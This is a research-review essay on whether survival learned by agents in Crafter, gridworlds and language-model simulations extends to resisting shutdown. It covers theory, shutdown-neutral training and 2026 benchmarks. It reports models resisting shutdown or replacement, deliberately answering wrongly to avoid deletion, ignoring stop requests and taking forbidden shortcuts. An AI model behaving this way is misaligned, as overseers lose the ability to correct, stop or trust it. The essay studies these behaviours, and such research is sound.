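Experiments on people have a similar difficulty. In some, participants learn to press keys for snacks, then eat one of the snacks until they are full. Researchers have classed those who still press the key for that snack as acting out of habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran a version with money, in which one outcome came to mean a loss, and analysed results from 107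 students. Far fewer responded as if by habit, and those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

A fair test in Crafter would likewise let the agent learn that death has become harmless. The researchers could put a blue border around the picture whenever the free-respawn rule applies. In training, they would show the border only when the agent's water level was full, and the agent could learn what it means by stepping into lava. They would then freeze the network and show the border while the agent was thirsty. If the agent drinks because it would lose later reward by dying, it should now drink less, and if it drinks out of habit, the border should make little difference. Even then, an agent might keep drinking because it had learned only that the border makes lava safe.

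## Whether learned survival extends to new situations and to being switched off

An agent trained in Crafter has died many times from dangers in the game, such as thirst, zombies and lava, but its training never included a person switching it off. If researchers later added an off switch to the game, the agent's response to it would depend on how it generalised from those dangers.

### Goals that fit the training

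Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, analyse this kind of situation mathematically. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one the designers used. A Crafter policy that acts out of habit may not have such a goal.

Training limits the agent to goals for which its learned action is the best one in every state it visited. Krakovna and Kramar call the reward functions that meet this condition the *training-compatible goal set*. Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both compatible goals, because they led to the same behaviour in training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

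In the shutdown version of the problem, the agent arrives in a state it has never seen. One action shuts it down permanently, and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. The agent can't return to any state from its training, and no reward is negative.

Suppose that the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice. The shutdown state gives its reward once, and we can call this reward *a*. Suppose also that the agent could instead reach some other state and keep returning to it, with a reward of *b* each time. Let V be the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted, and suppose that V is greater than 1. The proof then takes four steps:

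1. Shutdown is the best choice, so *a* is at least V × *b*, which makes *a* larger than *b*.
2. Swap the two rewards. Shutting down now gives *b*, and returning to the other state gives V × *a*.
3. V × *a* is larger than *b*, so the new goal favours avoiding shutdown.
4. The swap changed rewards only in states that the agent never visited in training, so the new goal fits the training as well as the old one did.

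If there are *n* states like this, each goal that favours shutdown can be paired with *n* different goals that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is half when there is one such state and 90% when there are nine. Turner and colleagues used the same kind of swap for agents with arbitrary rewards, and Krakovna and Kramar apply it to the goals compatible with training.

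The last step of the proof works only if the agent could not reach the unfamiliar states during training. Otherwise, a large reward in one of them could have made going there better, under the new goal, than what the agent actually did.

The discount factor determines which states the proof can use. If an agent can visit a state once every 100 steps, starting 100 steps from now, V is about 0.58 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 2.9 at 0.997. The proof can use this state only at 0.997. Agents that give more weight to the distant future therefore have more compatible goals that favour staying on.

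An off switch in an ordinary Crafter map wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions. The agent could walk away from the switch and go back to mining, so it would be choosing between shutdown and a life whose rewards it had already learned. Crafter's health reward is also sometimes negative. The agent's behavior would then depend mainly on how it valued being off. It should avoid the switch if it treated shutdown like death and expected more reward from continuing, but it might step on the switch by accident if it treated it as another harmless object.

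### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

The fraction n/(n + 1) is a share of goals. Krakovna and Kramar turn it into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. They list this among the simplifying assumptions they would like later work to relax.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers it implausible to assume that agents learn nothing from training about unfamiliar states. Someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. Even a person who has never been in this situation has learned enough about theft and cruelty to walk away. If an agent had learned nothing from training about unfamiliar states, its chance of walking away would be at most one half, and would fall as the number of other options grew. Language models do better because they learn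 general features of situations, such as what counts as stealing. Thorstad expects a model with experience of similar requests to apply it to an unfamiliar request to shut down.

The objection shows that we can't predict an agent's behaviour by counting the goals compatible with its training, but agents may still generalise in ways their designers don't want. The agent in CoinRun ran to the end of the level, so it didn't behave as if it had picked a compatible goal at random, but reaching the end was still the wrong goal.

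The objection also depends on the agent having relevant experience. Thorstad grants that current training may include too few shutdown requests, and a Crafter agent's training includes none. Its closest experience is of creatures that approach and hurt it, such as zombies. It might therefore treat a person coming to switch it off as a zombie if the two looked alike, or otherwise as a harmless animal such as a cow.

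For smaller changes of setting, Gunter and colleagues proved a more reassuring result. If all policies with close to the highest possible reward shut down within a certain average time in one environment, then policies that are close enough to optimal in a sufficiently similar environment take at most one step longer on average. The exception is a change that creates a state closely resembling shutdown but that the agent can leave. Even a tiny change of this kind can stop the agent from ever shutting down. The theorem also applies only to agents that shut down in the original environment, so it does not cover an agent trained to survive for as long as possible.

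### Gridworlds with a button that delays the end

In AI Safety Gridworlds (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues tested shutdown in a game much simpler than Crafter, a small grid where an interruption could stop the agent. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports that an agent trained with Rainbow allowed the interruption, while one trained with A2C, a relative of PPO, learned to resist it. Rainbow estimates what an action is worth if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, so an interruption has little effect on its estimates. A2C learns from the rewards that actually follow, which are lower when the agent is interrupted.

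Thornley and colleagues built grids in which an agent collects coins before time runs out. In their main example, a run lasts four steps, but stepping on a button adds four more. The agent's best option is a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 3 in a long one. Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward for coins almost always pressed the button and then collected the coin worth 3.

The researchers trained another ten agents to be neutral about how long a run lasts. These agents played the same grid many times in a row, and the reward for a coin of value *c* was

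λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is 0.9, *i* is the current run's number in the series, N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one twice. In the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 if it chooses the long one again and about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. Since the agent can't tell which run it is in, it does best to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can in the time available.

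*Neutrality* measures how evenly the agent chooses between lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of coins the agent collects out of those it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with neural networks and tested them on grids not used in training. The table gives the results of both studies. The first study's results come from the May 2026 version of its paper.

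| Agents | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, neutral training | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, neutral training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, same grid | 0.199 | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time, which in the first study was the longer one. The measure doesn't show which length an agent prefers, because an agent would score 0 whether it always chose the longer length or always let the run end early.

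These agents learned to delay what the researchers call shutdown because a longer run let them reach a better coin, even though staying on earned no reward in itself. This is a very simple case of the incentive that instrumental convergence describes. But the agents had trained with the button and the time limit. The tests on new grids changed the layout and kept the same kind of ending, so they can't show what an agent would do about a kind of ending it had never encountered.

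Cullen and colleagues came closer to that with a small language model. They trained it on written versions of the coin task, then gave it 100 scenarios in which it could influence a human overseer in order to keep running. The model trained with ordinary rewards did so in 91% of them, and the model trained for neutrality in 47%. A later write-up of the project, *Towards shutdownable agents* (June 2026), describes tests in which two larger models could make an early shutdown less likely. Doing so raised a model's expected score overall but lowered its score for a run of any given length.

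| Model | Average probability of paying to influence shutdown, before neutral training | After neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Neutral training therefore carried over to a new kind of choice. However, the models often chose to influence shutdown even before training on coins. Since a language model may already have this tendency, it is hard to attribute the 91% in the earlier experiment to training on coins. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown in some cases where doing so would have improved its score for every length, so it had partly learned a cruder rule than the intended one.

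Thorstad points out that a neutral agent keeps ending half of its runs early however many coins a longer run would bring. The measure of usefulness doesn't count the coins lost this way, because it compares the agent only with others whose runs have the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

In Crafter, neutral training might even discourage drinking. It aims to produce agents that never give anything up to change how long they run, and a trip to the lake takes time and helps the agent largely by prolonging its life. To avoid this, the designers would have to treat death as an event within a run and only shutdown as the end of the run. The agent could then be neutral about shutdown and still avoid dying of thirst.

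### Language models in a survival world

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) puts language models into a world much like Crafter's without training them there. The simulation resembles Sugarscape, a classic model of simple creatures competing for food. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid, and each sees only its immediate surroundings. Moving uses two units of energy and standing still uses one, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can collect energy, share it, use 150 units to produce offspring, or attack another agent to take its energy. The prompts describe the world and the available actions but include no instruction to survive.

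The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. These percentages are consistent with six trials per model, so 83.3% probably means five out of six.

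In another test, models were told to fetch a treasure. The path to it was safe in one version and crossed deadly poison in the other. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always followed the instruction when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. Three other models followed it every time in both versions. On the poisoned path, these three got about half as far on average as models did on the safe one, which suggests that the poison killed them. Refusing the poisoned path may therefore not show self-preservation, since a model aiming only to get the treasure would also have had little reason to take it.

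Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text has given the models survival-oriented habits. The tendency varies widely between models, and "survival instinct" is a strong name for it. Language models learn from text full of people and animals that fight over food, flee danger and refuse suicidal orders. A model that continues such a story plausibly will often make its character try to survive.

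One result supports this explanation. When a different prompt presented the simulation as a game, GPT-4o's attacks fell from 83.3% of trials to 16.7%, although an agent with no energy still died. People behave differently in games, so the new wording may have changed the kind of character the model was playing. It could also have made death seem less serious, in which case even a model that really was trying to protect itself would attack less. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often with either prompt.

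The experiment is weak evidence for instrumental convergence because, in the trials with two agents, the models had no task that surviving could help them complete. Unlike a Crafter agent, they also had not learned from dying in the experiment's world. If they tried to survive, the tendency came from their earlier training.

### Tests of shutdown in 2026

Crafter agents can't read a request to stop, so most tests of shutdown now use language models that work with software tools. Three projects show how much the results depend on the definition. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a simulated person give the model a decision about the model's own future. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a request to stop into recordings of programming work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives models office-style computing tasks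 that a shortcut, usually forbidden, could help them finish.

| Study | Models | What counts | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 15 | acting to prevent, delay or reverse one's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining | 26.4% of 6,944 episodes |
| Biyani and colleagues | 7 | not stopping after a genuine request to stop | 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% in three settings |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | 10 | taking the shortcut, which in some tasks keeps a machine or process running | 5.1% of 1,680 runs |

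Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of self-preservation in the study by Zhang and colleagues, at 64%, but failed to stop in at most 1.1% of cases in any setting of *ShutdownMod*. Zhang and colleagues wrote their basic scenarios to combine eight pressures, including a severe consequence for the model and little chance that anybody would check its decision. Biyani and colleagues mostly interrupted ordinary work with a short instruction. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would resist shutdown in everyday use.

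Unclear instructions are the best-documented confound. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models were solving maths problems when they were told that requesting the next one would shut them down. Three of the most capable kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested three models with clearer wording that explained either how to comply or the reason for the request, and the resistance disappeared.

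A model may also keep working when it cannot verify that a request to stop is genuine. Biyani and colleagues gave their models a way to check who had sent the request. Without it, the share of cases in which models kept working on one set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23.0% for Claude Fable 5. Some of this caution is useful, because a model that stops at any written request is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid unauthorised requests in the data that the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, while Fable 5 stopped for one.

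Some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine. The reasons they gave included that the task was important and that it was nearly finished. This resembles Russell's coffee robot, which has a reason to stay on only until it delivers the coffee. Stated reasons can be wrong, though, and the models gave none for about half of their refusals on one set of tasks. The test also begins when the request arrives, so it would miss a model that had discouraged its operator from sending one.

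Zhang and colleagues tried to separate models' concern for the task from their concern for themselves. Models cited their own fate in 37% of the episodes with self-preservation, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of all episodes in which the model cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. In another comparison, models deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes if a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% if the score had no such consequence.

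These comparisons are better evidence than the overall rate, because the scenarios differ mainly in what happens to the model. They suggest that some behaviour depends on the model's own fate, though this behaviour may still come from role-play. Other behaviour counted as self-preservation protects something other than the model. When a user asked a coding assistant to uninstall itself, it resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when its memory held a clinic's only copy of some notes. Zhang and colleagues also count a model as delaying when it hands a decision back to the person who delegated it, though they accept that this can be reasonable.

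Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used ordinary, low-stakes tasks to make role-play less likely. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the 86 cases in which a model took a shortcut. Making the permitted route impossible, so that models couldn't finish the task without a shortcut, raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points, more than any other change. Stressing how critical success was had no comparable effect. The instrumental convergence argument would predict the increase, but several of the shortcuts, such as using another team's budget, have nothing to do with survival.

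### An experiment for Crafter

None of these studies ran a shutdown test on an agent trained in Crafter or Minecraft, and such a test may not exist yet. It would be worth running on a Crafter agent, because that agent has learned to survive without being trained on stories about survival. A Minecraft agent built on a language model would be less suitable, because the language model has been trained on such stories.

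The simplest version would add an operator to the game after training, a new character who walks up to the player and switches it off. This would reveal little. The agent couldn't know what the operator does, so the test would mostly measure how it reacts to an unfamiliar shape. The researchers would have to include the operator in training, with three groups of agents:

| What happens when the operator reaches the player | Flag c | Expected behaviour |
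|---|---|---|
| The episode ends | 0 | avoids the operator while reward remains |
| The episode ends | 1 | little avoidance |
| Nothing | 1 | little avoidance |

The second group would lose nothing by being switched off, because the algorithm would treat it like a time limit. A difference between the first two groups would show that avoidance came from how the algorithm treats the ending. The researchers could also measure how much agents in the first group will give up to stay on. If the operator would otherwise reach the agent at once, a detour that delays all its reward by 20 steps is worth taking when the chance of being switched off is above about 18% at a discount factor of 0.99, or about 6% at 0.997.

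A second experiment would test whether survival training extends to being switched off. During training, a red border would appear around the picture whenever the player was one step from death. One group of agents would train with permanent death, and another would revive on the spot and lose nothing. The researchers would then freeze both networks and add an off switch that neither group had seen. The red border would appear when the player stood next to the switch. They would also test the same switch without the border, to measure how the agents react to an unfamiliar object.

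If the agents trained with final death were the only ones to turn away from the switch, and did so only when the border appeared, what they had learned about dying would have extended to being switched off. They might still have learned only to back away from red borders. To test whether they would also disable the switch, the researchers could add a lever that does this and let both groups learn, in a separate room with no switch, that pulling the lever makes the border disappear.
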